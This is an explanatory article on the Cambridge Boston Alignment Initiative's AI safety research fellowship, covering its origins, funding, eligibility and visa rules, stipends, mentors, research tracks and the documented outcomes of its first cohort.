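# The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Summer Research Fellowship

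## The organisation behind the fellowship and its editions

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Summer Research Fellowship is a paid, full-time research programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that lasts eight or nine weeks. Each fellow is a student or recent graduate who works on an AI safety project and meets weekly with a mentor, who is an outside researcher. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a nonprofit founded in 2022, runs the fellowship from its office in Harvard Square and took the first cohort in summer 2025.

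AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend them to pursue. AI safety research includes alignment, along with ways to stop people misusing capable models, tests for dangerous abilities, interpretability (research into what happens inside a model when it produces an output), and the laws and standards that might govern the companies building these systems. Its practitioners have large harms in mind. *Our Mission*, by the AI Safety Student Team, a group of Harvard students that CBAI supports, gives as examples the use of AI to design chemical or biological weapons and gradual automation that leaves people unable to steer events.

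Supervision is scarce for newcomers to this field. In late 2022 the organisers of the Harvard and MIT student groups wrote, in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, that they would probably soon have many more students able to help with research than mentors to support them. That autumn they had paired 20 students with mentors in a term-time programme, but it started only in late October and most of the students did not get much research done. A full-time summer fellowship with a mentor avoids the constraints of the term calendar, and because it is paid, students can take it in place of an ordinary summer job.

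### From a bootcamp to a fellowship

The student groups are slightly older than CBAI. According to Harvard Magazine (2024), the Harvard group began in spring 2022, with a philanthropic donor paying for its office and operations. It was then called the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) and is now the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) also began in 2022. Over about three months that autumn, a weekly paper-reading group of about 15 Harvard and MIT students grew into two large organisations. Their introductory reading programme drew more than 230 applicants and enrolled about 130, of whom around 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote their update. More than a dozen organisers ran the groups' activities, each working more than ten hours a week.

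The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) came out of this growth. Its four founders signed the announcement by first name: Kuhan (Jeyapragasan), Trevor (Levin), Xander (Davies) and Alexandra. They said CBAI would increase the number of talented researchers working on AI risk by supporting research, outreach and infrastructure in the Boston area, which they thought would benefit from more office space, advanced programmes, events and jobs. They also believed that undergraduates and graduate students can quickly start doing valuable work on these risks, an assumption the fellowship still relies on.

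In January 2023 CBAI and the student groups planned the first programme, a machine-learning bootcamp for students who cared about AI safety but had little technical experience. Its curriculum was modelled on that of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. CBAI also supported a three-day workshop on AI governance in Washington the following month. Phosphorous, Davies and colleagues (2023) advertised the workshop on behalf of the two groups in *Apply to HAIST/MAIA’s AI Governance Workshop in DC (Feb 17-20)*.

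The bootcamps have continued with CAMBRIA, the Cambridge Bootcamp for Research in Interpretability and Alignment, which MAIA hosts with CBAI outside term. According to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*, it aims to teach people to replicate machine-learning papers in code, and it requires only comfort with Python programming and introductory linear algebra. A participant's account, *CAMBRIA's 1st edition*, describes three intense weeks with 20 people, most of them from American universities but a few from as far away as Australia, Vietnam and Argentina. Unlike this training, the fellowship asks participants for new work.

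CBAI received two grants in January 2023 that paid for bootcamps and a student research programme at Harvard and MIT, according to Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*. Unlike that programme, the summer fellowship is full time and takes people from anywhere.

### The tie to the Harvard and MIT groups

MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA* calls CBAI the "parent organization" of MAIA and describes AISST as a sister group that CBAI also supports. CBAI provides this support through fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives and manages money for a group that is not itself a charity. A funder makes a grant to CBAI and specifies that it is for the students' offices and running costs. The groups also share rooms and people with the fellowship. *Apply Now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety*, CBAI's call for the spring 2026 cycle, promised fellows a workspace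 shared with AISST and MAIA, along with joint workshops and guest speakers.

The fellowship is open to people from outside Harvard and MIT. The summer 2026 call, which Ogar (2026) reposted in *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship in AI Safety 2026 (Fully-funded)*, invited undergraduates, master's and doctoral students, postdocs and recent graduates, and set no condition about where they studied. CBAI offered housing to those coming from outside Cambridge. It does not sponsor visas, so in effect eligibility is restricted more by nationality than by university.

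### Editions so far

Most public information about the editions comes from CBAI's own announcements, including some reposted by other people. The numbers of places below are therefore those advertised by CBAI or a listing site, not counts of the people who attended. CBAI's calls for later editions do not give the size of earlier cohorts.

| Edition | Dates | Length | Places advertised | Source for places |
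|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | June 23 to August 17, 2025 | 8 weeks | Up to 15 | CBAI's call |
| Spring 2026 | February 2 to April 10, 2026 | 10 weeks | Up to 15 | CBAI's call |
| Summer 2026 | June 8 to August 10, 2026 | 9 weeks | 30 (unconfirmed) | An outside listing |

The first row comes from the call by the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (2025), which a forum user passed on. The figure of 30 for summer 2026 is less certain. It comes from AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026* (2026), an entry on a website that compiles events in the field, with a link to CBAI's own page. Ogar's copy of the call gives no number. Thirty is plausible, since CBAI said in a job advert for 2026, *Program Lead, AIxBio*, that it planned to "double the fellowship cohort", and doubling 15 gives 30. But a plan and a third-party listing don't establish how many fellows arrived in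 June.

CBAI called the spring 2026 cycle the "second iteration" of its Spring Research Fellowship, probably counting the summer 2025 fellowship as the first rather than an earlier spring edition. In the spring call, it credited its "inaugural" cohort with largely the same successes that it credited elsewhere to the summer 2025 cohort. The spring cycle is full time and falls in the middle of a university term, so it probably suits people between degrees better than enrolled students.

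There is no good evidence that the fellowship ran in 2024, and CBAI called the 2025 cohort "inaugural", which suggests that it did not. The confusion may come from the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), which advertised two summer "fellowships" in *2024 Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowship and Socials in Boston* (2024). Both were eight-week introductory reading groups that met once a week. *AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* (2024), the group's long account of its members' work that summer, does not mention a CBAI fellowship.

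In the same job advert, CBAI also announced fall, spring and summer cycles for 2026 and a team four times the size. The spring and summer calls appeared, but there is no sign of one for fall 2026.

The job was to found a second fellowship, on the overlap between AI and biosecurity, which includes studying whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. CBAI wanted a programme lead to start in May 2026, at a salary of $110,000 to $130,000. The lead would design the programme from the selection of fellows onwards, recruit mentors and manage a separate set of research managers (CBAI employees who coach fellows on their projects). CBAI named SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, among the partners. In the advert, it warned applicants that the programme was still in its early stages and that they should expect "significant ambiguity".

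### Money and board

CBAI's main known funder is Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It made one grant specifically for the fellowship. Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists it at $350,000 "to support its Summer Research Fellowship". The entry is undated, but the grant was probably for summer 2025, because the entry uses the funder's old name and CBAI had held no other edition before the renaming. With 15 places that summer, the grant would be about $23,000 a place. The stipend was $8,000, leaving about $15,000 a place for housing, meals, computing and staff.

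The rest of Open Philanthropy's support went mostly to other things. The table lists the other grants to CBAI that Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Longterm Wiki have published.

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $284,629 (two grants) | Bootcamps in Berkeley and Cambridge; student research programme at Harvard and MIT | Longterm Wiki |
| Undated, after February 2023 | $151,678 | Office lease for HAIST | Open Philanthropy |
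| 2023 | $550,000 | AI safety education and outreach at Harvard | Good Ventures |
| December 2023 | $612,470 | Running costs and office for MAIA | Good Ventures |
| Undated, after December 2023 | $78,000 | Workshop for organisers of university AI groups | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Running costs of AISST and MAIA | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | $140,000 | Conference on artificial general intelligence, by AISST members with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center | Longterm Wiki |
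| Undated | $387,741 | Outreach and education, including the Harvard and MIT groups | Open Philanthropy |

Together with the fellowship grant, these grants total about $3.7 million. Two thirds of that was solely for the two student groups' offices, running costs and outreach, and a little under a tenth was for the fellowship. On this evidence, CBAI mainly supported AISST and MAIA for most of its history, and the fellowship is a recent addition. None of these grants is for the 2026 editions, so it is unclear who paid for those editions.

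Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*, which copies figures from CBAI's tax filings, shows revenue of about $1.5 million in 2023 and $2.0 million in 2024, with spending of $1.1 million in each year. Assets rose from $374,343 to about $1.36 million. CBAI therefore began the year of its first fellowship with assets worth more than a year's spending, though a good part of them was presumably the October 2024 money reserved for the student groups.

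Grantable's companion profile of grants received lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as the largest funder over those two years, with $2.4 million. This money was probably paid on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Community foundations often pay out money on the advice of donors, and the foundation's 2023 payment to CBAI was $550,000, exactly the sum that Open Philanthropy recommended for outreach at Harvard. The other two funders in the profile are the Good Ventures Foundation and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Together the three gave about $3.5 million, roughly CBAI's whole revenue for 2023 and 2024.

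The 2024 filing also lists CBAI's officers, with Jeyapragasan as president, Levin as secretary and Sam Marks as a board member, each working one hour a week with no recorded pay. Annie Barnett was treasurer, working 40 hours a week, until June 2024, when Carson Ezell, a Harvard undergraduate and AISST member, took over at five hours a week. Marks had organised the big introductory reading programme of 2022 and by 2024 was a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic.

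Levin has also worked for the funder, Open Philanthropy. Its staff biography describes Levin as a co-founder of CBAI who joined Open Philanthropy in June 2023, so the two roles overlapped in 2024. The published grant entries do not name the staff who handled the grants.

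## How fellows are chosen, paid and supervised

CBAI and the mentors share the choice of fellows. In the summer 2026 call, which Ogar reposted, CBAI listed four steps:

1. The applicant fills in a general form.
2. CBAI interviews the applicant for 15 minutes.
3. The applicant answers a question or does a test task from the mentor, if the mentor has set one. Applicants to technical streams also go through a code screening, which checks their programming.
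4. The mentor interviews the applicant.

The selection process was looser in 2025 than in 2026. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) planned to review the applications, hold an online interview of 15 to 30 minutes, and finish with "Mentor interview, task, or follow-up questions". A mentor could apparently accept someone based on a task or a few answers. In both 2026 calls, the mentor interview was a separate step, and CBAI had added the code screening.

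The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) also changed the order of its selection steps between the two 2026 cycles. In its spring call, the mentor's question, test task or code screening came before CBAI's own interview. For summer, the interview came first. CBAI gave no reason, but the summer order saves work if CBAI rejects some applicants at the interview, because they don't have to do the task and nobody has to mark it.

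For the spring cycle, CBAI's website listed the projects each mentor wanted to pursue and the qualifications they were looking for, so applicants could see in advance whom they might work with. An applicant who impressed CBAI could presumably still be rejected because no mentor had a suitable project.

Research managers also help select fellows. In the job advert *Research Manager, AI Safety*, CBAI asked them to review and interview candidates and to look for "strong epistemic standards", which roughly means careful reasoning about evidence. In 2026, CBAI was still developing how it matched fellows with mentors. It advertised for a *Research Program Associate, AI Safety* to design that system and improve selection, but the job started in May, after the summer deadline of April 12.

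It's hard to tell how selective the fellowship is. Opportunities for Youth's *Apply Now* (2026), a listing for the summer edition, calls it "highly competitive" without giving figures, and CBAI's calls for applications don't give the number of past applicants.

Since the first edition, CBAI has allowed more time between the application deadline and the start of the fellowship. In 2025, applications closed on May 18, five weeks before the fellowship began. The gap was seven weeks for spring 2026 and eight for summer 2026. The spring deadline may have moved, since a reply under the call for applications gave a 95% chance of a few days' extension. In the first two cycles, CBAI reviewed applications as they arrived and urged people to apply early.

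### Who can apply

Students at any level, postdocs and recent graduates can apply if they are 18 or older. *Research Fellow (Spring 2026)*, an AI-generated listing on an effective altruism opportunities board, also lists early-career professionals as eligible for the spring edition. CBAI doesn't ask for a particular degree or a publication record, although a mentor may.

The strict requirement is permission to work in the United States, because CBAI does not sponsor visas. It accepts international students at American universities who can work under Curricular Practical Training (CPT) or Optional Practical Training (OPT), two work permissions for F-1 student visa holders. Harvard International Office's *Working in the U.S. as a Student* describes CPT as covering work integral to a degree's curriculum, and students can use it only before they graduate. OPT allows 12 months of work, before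 or after graduation, for each level of degree earned in the United States.

These rules exclude most people who live and study abroad. A doctoral student in Bangalore without American work rights, for example, cannot take part. Applicants who already study in the United States may also be ineligible, because both permissions require a full academic year in F-1 status first. Someone who arrived in autumn 2025 could not have used either one for the spring edition in February.

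According to the Harvard International Office's *F-1 Curricular Practical Training (CPT)*, students must also show that they will receive academic credit for the work, and availability differs between Harvard's schools and degree programmes. Harvard students may be able to work up to 20 hours a week in term and more in official vacations, so a full-time fellowship can fit in summer but not in spring. OPT is more flexible, but it is limited to 12 months, and a nine-week fellowship before graduation would use about two of them.

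Applicants in 2025 could easily miss the visa rule. A commenter on a forum copy of that year's call noted that the rule was "pretty important" but appeared only at the end of the application form. The form's wording, as the commenter quoted it, mentioned OPT but not CPT. In the spring 2026 call, CBAI stated the work permit requirement near the top and named both permissions.

In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) proposed a fee of $70,000 for a student's initial OPT and $30,000 for any later OPT. Universities would have to pay it when they recommend a student for OPT of any type, according to *Trump Proposes $70K Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (Alonso, 2026). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposes the rule. Its submission, *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training* (Shen, 2026), warned that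 a student who does an internship before graduating and then works afterwards could incur the fee more than once. A summer fellow who is still studying could be in that position, and few universities would pay seven times the summer 2026 stipend for nine weeks of work.

The fee is still a proposal. *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions* (Alonso, 2026) reports that the public comment period closed on November 9 with nearly 9,000 comments. Students approved before the fee takes effect won't have to pay it. If the government adopts the proposal unchanged, CPT will probably be the main route into the fellowship for international students. Recent graduates can't use CPT, so many of them would lose access.

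### Stipend, housing and computing

Housing and meals come on top of the stipend. The table compares the terms in CBAI's three calls.

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $8,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Length | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Stipend per week | $1,000 | $800 | About $1,111 |
| Housing | A place to live, or up to $2,500 a month | A place to live | A place to live, for fellows from outside Cambridge |
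| Free meals | Daily lunch and dinner | Weekday lunch and dinner | Weekday lunch and dinner |
| Computing | Yes, no amount given | Up to $10,000 | Up to $10,000 |
| Time with mentor | No hours given | 1–2 hours a week | 1–2 hours a week |
| Extension funding | No mention | Up to 4 months | Up to 6 months |

Spring fellows were paid the least per week because CBAI kept the stipend at $8,000 but made the fellowship two weeks longer. The weekly rate for summer 2026 was 39% higher than the spring rate and 11% higher than the summer 2025 rate. It comes to about $28 an hour before tax for a 40-hour week.

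At the 2025 ceiling, two months of housing was worth $5,000, well over half the stipend. For summer 2026, Opportunities for Youth mentions Harvard dormitories and Airbnb lets for fellows from outside the Boston metropolitan area, but Ogar's copy of the call has "outside of Cambridge" instead. Someone who already lives in Boston would get housing only under Ogar's wording.

The computing budget pays for API credits, which let fellows use commercial AI models through code, and for GPUs, the processors on which researchers train and run their own models. For summer 2026, the maximum budget equaled the stipend. A fellow running many experiments on large models could plausibly spend much of it, while one writing about regulation may need almost none. CBAI also offered summer 2026 fellows support to present their work at conferences and workshops.

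Stipends and housing for 15 fellows in summer 2025 would cost roughly $195,000. Stipends of $8,000 each come to $120,000, and two months' housing at $2,500 a month each adds $75,000. The grant described in Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative 2025 Summer Fellowship* was $350,000, which would leave $155,000 for everything else, or a little over $10,000 a fellow.

This estimate uses advertised maximums, not CBAI's accounts, and a smaller cohort or one with several local fellows would have cost less. Still, the remainder looks small if fellows used a lot of computing. If CBAI had offered its later $10,000 computing budget in 2025 and every fellow had spent it, computing would have cost $150,000, leaving $5,000 for meals, staff and events. Either fellows used much less than that or CBAI had other money.

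### Mentors and research managers

The mentor and fellow decide on the research topic. They meet for one or two hours a week, or 9 to 18 hours over a nine-week summer. That is not much for someone new to research, and a fellow who gets stuck the day after a meeting could lose most of a week. In spring 2026, CBAI expected fellows with mentors in the Cambridge area to work from the mentor's lab at least one day a week, which gave them more contact with the mentor's colleagues.

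Research managers support fellows between meetings with their mentors. According to CBAI's job advert, managers often meet fellows one-to-one and give feedback on their progress. They might help a fellow debug an experiment, organise the reading for a literature review, collect and analyse data, or work out how to test a hypothesis. They also talk to mentors to make sure each project has clear objectives.

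CBAI said that managers "won't set research directions or objectives; mentors and fellows own that." Managers may become co-authors if they contribute enough and both the mentor and the fellow agree. CBAI told applicants for the role to look elsewhere if they mainly wanted to lead their own research. It asked for research experience and skill at giving feedback, including on topics outside the manager's expertise, and considered published work in AI safety a bonus.

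When mentors are scarce, this arrangement lets them spend their few hours on questions that need an expert, but it depends on the managers having enough time. For spring 2026, CBAI promised one research manager for technical work and one for governance. If they split the 15 fellows evenly, each would coach seven or eight. Maite, CBAI's director of operations, had advertised for two managers in *CBAI is hiring Research Managers*, one of them for only about 20 hours a week. In the later advert, which offered $100,000 to $145,000 a year, CBAI allotted 70% of the job to fellows' research and the rest to running the programme.

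### The working week and the end of the fellowship

Fellows can use CBAI's office at any hour. In its summer 2026 call, CBAI promised weekly workshops and speaker events, and fellows can also talk to one another at the weekday lunches and dinners. In 2025, fellows on the two joint tracks with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and MIT's FutureTech group could also use offices at those universities.

According to CBAI's job adverts, research managers design reading groups and write a weekly brief on developments in the field. The programme associate would add activities such as lightning talks, where people present their work in a few minutes. CBAI also wanted a Fellowship Operations Associate to organise cohort dinners, book travel for visiting speakers and mentors, and find venues for poster days, where fellows would show their results. These staff were due to start in May 2026, so the adverts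 are better evidence of CBAI's plans for that summer than of what the 2025 fellows did.

None of the three calls for applications requires a final product. In spring 2026, CBAI told applicants that they could contribute to research papers, blog posts or demonstrations. This allows projects of very different sizes, including some that a fellow cannot finish in eight or ten weeks.

Extension funding pays fellows to continue those projects for some months after the fellowship ends. By the time of the spring 2026 call, about half of the first cohort had received it, for between one and four months each. If CBAI filled all 15 places in 2025, that was seven or eight people. CBAI offered up to four months to spring 2026 fellows and up to six to summer 2026 fellows.

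A six-month extension, the maximum, would last nearly three times as long as the summer fellowship. A fellow who began on June 8, 2026 and received the maximum could work on the same question until about February 2027. CBAI hasn't said in its calls how much it pays per month or how it decides who gets an extension, and it described the 2026 offer only as for fellows "interested in continuing their research". International students would presumably need work permission for the extra months as well. For those on OPT, a nine-week fellowship and a six-month extension would together use about eight of the 12 months.

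## What fellows research, with whom, and what has come of it

For summer 2026, CBAI sorted its projects into four tracks: technical AI safety, AI governance, technical governance, and the economics of transformative AI. The call that Ogar reposted describes the broad areas each track covers but doesn't list projects.

Technical AI safety is the broadest track. Besides interpretability and alignment, it includes robustness (whether a model still behaves well when given unusual or hostile inputs) and multi-agent safety (what happens when several AI systems interact). It also covers scalable oversight, which is supervising a system whose work people can't easily check, and formal verification, which is proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. A fellow might ask whether researchers can use a model's internal activity to work out reasoning it has written in code. In a job advert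 for research managers, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative also mentioned AI control, which aims to stop an AI system from doing damage even if it is trying to.

The AI governance track covers policy, regulation and international coordination. It would suit research into which measures against AI risks organisations are using and which they are neglecting. That question comes from *Senior Researcher*, a job advert from MIT FutureTech, a research group that works with CBAI.

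Technical governance covers policy questions that need engineering to answer, such as how to evaluate models, write standards or track computing power. One example is whether an inspector could tell from a data centre's records if a company had trained a model above a legal size limit.

The economics track covers growth, productivity, jobs, industrial strategy and market concentration. CBAI invites both empirical work and modelling. A fellow could use payroll data or a theoretical model to study whether employers cut staff when AI takes over half the tasks in a job, or hire more people to do the other half.

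In its 2025 call, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative mentioned the two joint streams with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and MIT FutureTech but didn't list subjects like this. FutureTech was still a collaborator in summer 2026, but Berkman Klein doesn't appear in Ogar's copy of that year's call.

### Mentors and local research groups

In its calls, CBAI names the institutions that mentors are affiliated with, but not the mentors themselves.

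| Edition | Universities | Other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Harvard, MIT, Northeastern | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Redwood Research |
| Spring 2026 | Harvard, MIT | Google DeepMind, UK AI Security Institute, Institute for Progress, Center for a New American Security |
| Summer 2026 | Harvard, MIT, Northeastern, Boston University | Institute for Progress, AVERI, RAND |

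Two of the names are guesses at what the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative meant. Its spring call lists "Center for a New American Study", presumably a mistake for the Center for a New American Security, and its summer 2026 call lists only "Boston".

The advertised mentor pool moved towards policy. In 2025 it included three companies that develop AI and four nonprofits that mostly do technical safety research. By summer 2026 CBAI named no AI companies, and the three outside organisations it named were two policy research institutes and AVERI, which works on auditing AI developers. The change may be smaller than this suggests, because both 2026 lists end with "others", so a mentor from Google DeepMind could still have taken part.

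For summer 2026, CBAI also promised "extensive collaboration" with five university groups. It listed this under networking, separately from mentorship, so members of these groups didn't necessarily mentor fellows.

- **Bau Lab, Northeastern.** David Bau's group studies interpretability. Bau has published with Sam Marks, the Anthropic researcher on CBAI's board.
- **Tegmark Lab, MIT.** The physicist Max Tegmark leads this group, which works on interpretability and on AI systems whose safety people could prove mathematically.
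- **Algorithmic Alignment Group, MIT.** Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group works on technical safeguards and on governance. The talks on Casper's home page, *Stephen Casper*, give an idea of the technical side. One is about latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and then train the model to resist it. Another is about the limits of training models on human feedback.
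- **FutureTech, MIT.** The group studies the technical and economic foundations of progress in computing, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us*. The AI Risk Initiative is a project within FutureTech that compiles databases of AI risks and of measures against them.
- **Science of Natural and Artificial Intelligence Group, Harvard.** As its name indicates, this group studies intelligence in living things as well as in machines.

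FutureTech is an obvious home for the economics track, though CBAI did not say which groups went with which tracks.

### What CBAI says the first cohort achieved

CBAI credits the summer 2025 fellows with a spotlight paper at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS, papers accepted at ICLR, reports that reached policymakers in Washington, a new research group, and jobs at AI safety organisations. NeurIPS and ICLR are two of the main machine-learning conferences. CBAI gives no names or titles for these outcomes, and its wording varies between announcements.

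The NeurIPS claim is the clearest case. CBAI's job advert said that the paper was at a workshop, but its spring and summer 2026 calls said only that fellows had "been accepted into NeurIPS", which most readers would take to mean the main conference. NeurIPS (2025) lists its workshops separately. The main conference reviews papers over several months and rejects about three quarters of them. Each workshop has its own organisers and reviewers, accepts shorter or unfinished work, and usually lets authors submit the same paper to a main conference later. A spotlight is a paper that the workshop's organisers pick out for special attention. This is a real distinction, especially for a project that began in June, but a much smaller one than a main-conference paper.

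The dates cast doubt on the ICLR claim. CBAI published the spring call before its deadline of December 14, 2025, but ICLR didn't announce decisions for its 2026 conference until late January. The 2025 conference took place in April, two months before the first fellows arrived. Unless CBAI edited the call later, it was probably counting papers that fellows had written before the fellowship. By the time of the job advert, for a post starting in May 2026, CBAI could have had acceptances for work done during the fellowship, but none can be traced to a particular fellow.

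In its spring call, CBAI says fellows have gone on to jobs at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley. In the job advert and the summer call, it names Goodfire and Redwood Research. These accounts may not conflict, since a fellow could have gone to Constellation and then to Redwood, which is also in Berkeley, or CBAI may have chosen different people to mention.

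One summer 2025 fellow certainly moved to Goodfire, starting as a research fellow in September 2025 and becoming a full-time research scientist in November. The fellow also co-wrote a paper on using interpretability to decode a language model's encoded reasoning, and the NeurIPS workshop accepted it as a spotlight. This is very likely the paper CBAI means, although it is unconfirmed that the work was a CBAI project.

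The Washington claim is harder to assess. CBAI said in the spring call that fellows had "presented" their reports to policymakers, but in the summer call it said they had "shared" them, which could mean by email rather than in a meeting. CBAI named neither the reports nor the offices that received them.

### A confirmed paper on AI risk mitigations

The best-documented output comes from the FutureTech stream. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Team* page lists Sophia Lloyd George, a Brown University student, among its former collaborators as a CBAI summer fellow. Lloyd George is also second of seven authors on a December 2025 paper, with CBAI as one of two affiliations. Given that date, the fellowship was almost certainly in summer 2025.

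Governments, companies and researchers have all published lists of measures to address AI risks, but they use the same terms differently. "Red teaming", for example, means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, but the published frameworks differ on who should do it and how. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) examines whether one classification can cover all these measures.

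The team chose 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025, including the International AI Safety Report, a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 1047. From these they extracted 831 mitigations, meaning actions that make a risk less likely or less harmful. They grouped the mitigations from four documents into a first classification, then tested it on further documents and revised it three times. The final version has four categories (governance and oversight, technical and security, operational process, and transparency and accountability) and 23 subcategories. Of the 831 mitigations, 815, or 98%, fit into it, and 248 fell under governance and oversight.

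The team also tried using language models to extract the mitigations. The models sometimes invented, merged or left out items, so people did the extraction. The models were more useful for suggesting where an item belonged, and a person checked each suggestion.

The 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because the team built the classification partly from the same documents they then used it to sort. The counts also depend heavily on how finely each document divides its advice. Two documents, one from the US standards agency NIST and one from the British government, supplied 373 of the 831 items, while the California bill supplied ten. A category's share of the mitigations is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Saeri and colleagues call the classification preliminary, and they chose the documents by judgement, not by a systematic search. It's still a reasonable project for a fellow,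 because the work divides into many small pieces and a newcomer can contribute without first mastering a technical field.

### Other fellows and later work

Catherine Simons, a master's student in computing at the University of Pennsylvania, also worked at FutureTech as a CBAI research fellow. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Catherine Simons* describes a role reviewing AI risk mitigations and how organisations respond to risks, but doesn't give the edition of the fellowship. In October 2026 the group thanked Simons for contributing to *Unmitigated?* by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), a FutureTech study of the same subject. Simons is not one of its eight authors.

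The researchers studied which AI risks the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge. They sampled the 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. From 539 documents, they used a language model to find passages acknowledging any of 24 risks, and had people check every classification. They then compared the results with the judgements of 272 experts.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Almost no company mentioned the concentration of power or the race to deploy AI at the expense of safety, two risks the experts ranked among the most severe. Saeri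 and colleagues point out that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it. The sample also leaves out several leading AI developers because they aren't listed on a stock exchange.

Lam Tran was a fellow in the other joint stream. Lawfare's contributor biography, *Lam Tran*, describes a "Summer 2025 AISST Fellow" at both the Berkman Klein Center and CBAI who worked on AI governance and is now a graduate student at Georgetown University. The fellowship title suggests that the Harvard student team helped run that stream. Tech Policy Press' *Lam Tran* adds that Tran is an analyst in Washington who focuses on technology policy and US-Asia relations. Neither biography refers to any of the reports that CBAI mentions, though Tran's career is plausible for someone who wrote one.

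Three people can therefore be placed in the summer 2025 cohort of up to 15. Will Fowler of Tufts University, who also has a CBAI title, is listed as a research assistant among the MIT AI Risk Initiative's current collaborators but may not have been a fellow. The work that can be traced is weighted towards FutureTech, probably because the group credits junior contributors and names the programme that sent them. Fellows in laboratories that credit only their own university would be much harder to find.

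No paper can yet be confirmed as the work of a summer 2026 fellow. The fellowship ended on August 10, and some fellows may still be working with extension funding. The first cohort's confirmed paper came out nearly four months after that cohort's fellowship ended, so the lack of a confirmed 2026 paper in early December is weak evidence about the quality of the 2026 projects.

### How other fellowships report their results

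According to Good Ventures, the stated aim of the grant Open Philanthropy recommended for the fellowship was for fellows to "produce meaningful research outputs". CBAI reports the successes but has published no list of fellows and projects, so there's no way to know how many other projects ended in a blog post, a negative result or nothing.

PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from fields such as biology and neuroscience into AI safety, was more open about its 2024 cohort. Its retrospective names all 12 fellows and describes what each one did, with video presentations. It includes work that had not got very far, such as a part-time fellow's "preliminary investigation" of whether mathematical measures of emergence could help evaluate AI systems. Another fellow, a journalist, spent the summer studying the field and has no research project listed.

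PIBBSS published feedback from mentors too. Six of the eight who rated the outcomes gave them at least 7 out of 10, and eight of nine said they were at least somewhat likely to mentor again. The listed highlights include one mentor's description of some of the interpretability work as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". The organisers admitted that the cohort needed to be more cohesive and that fellows needed more technical help with experiments and more support afterwards. They had also cut the closing retreat for lack of money, and came to think the retreat mattered more than they had expected.

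PIBBSS is still reporting on itself, and it gave the full version only to funders. Its fellows typically have a doctorate or are working on one, so their results aren't a fair benchmark for a programme that also takes undergraduates. But readers can see the weak projects as well as the strong ones, and CBAI could easily publish the same kind of list for its first cohort.

MATS, a research fellowship based mainly in Berkeley, had 98 fellows and 57 mentors in its ten-week summer 2025 program. Its cohort was more than six times the size of CBAI's, even if CBAI filled every place. MATS received 115 applications from would-be mentors. Every fellow's project appeared in a poster session, and ten fellows or teams gave spotlight talks. A program that large will produce several impressive papers and hires in most summers. At CBAI, one or two people can account for most of a list of achievements, and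 that list would look different if a single strong applicant had made another choice.

### Would the fellows have succeeded anyway?

Even a complete list of results would not show how much the fellowship contributed, because selective programmes choose people who are likely to do well, and some of them would have done well anyway. The fellow who went to Goodfire had already been a machine-learning research intern at Apple, and released a separate paper on how AI models learn from rewards in the same month that the fellowship began. CBAI may have steered this person towards interpretability, which would be valuable, but they already had research experience before the eight-week programme.

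The Harvard student group's output is another reason for caution. The group, the AI Safety Student Team, says its members released more than 24 papers and governance works in the summer of 2024, a year before CBAI's first summer cohort, and that undergraduates led or contributed substantially to many of them. Ambitious students around Cambridge were evidently finding mentors and publishing without the fellowship, although the group doesn't say how many had places on similar programmes elsewhere.

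The effect could be larger for fellows like Lloyd George or Simons, who were students at universities outside the Boston area and might not have joined an MIT research group on their own. But FutureTech's AI Risk Initiative also takes volunteers and people from other fellowships, so CBAI was not the only way to join.

CBAI is well placed to study whether the fellowship affects fellows' later publications and jobs. It could compare fellows, a year or two later, with applicants who passed CBAI's interview but didn't find a mentor, since the two groups would be similar. AI Safety Tracker lists a cohort of 30 for summer 2026, and even at that size CBAI would probably need data from several editions before a difference meant much.
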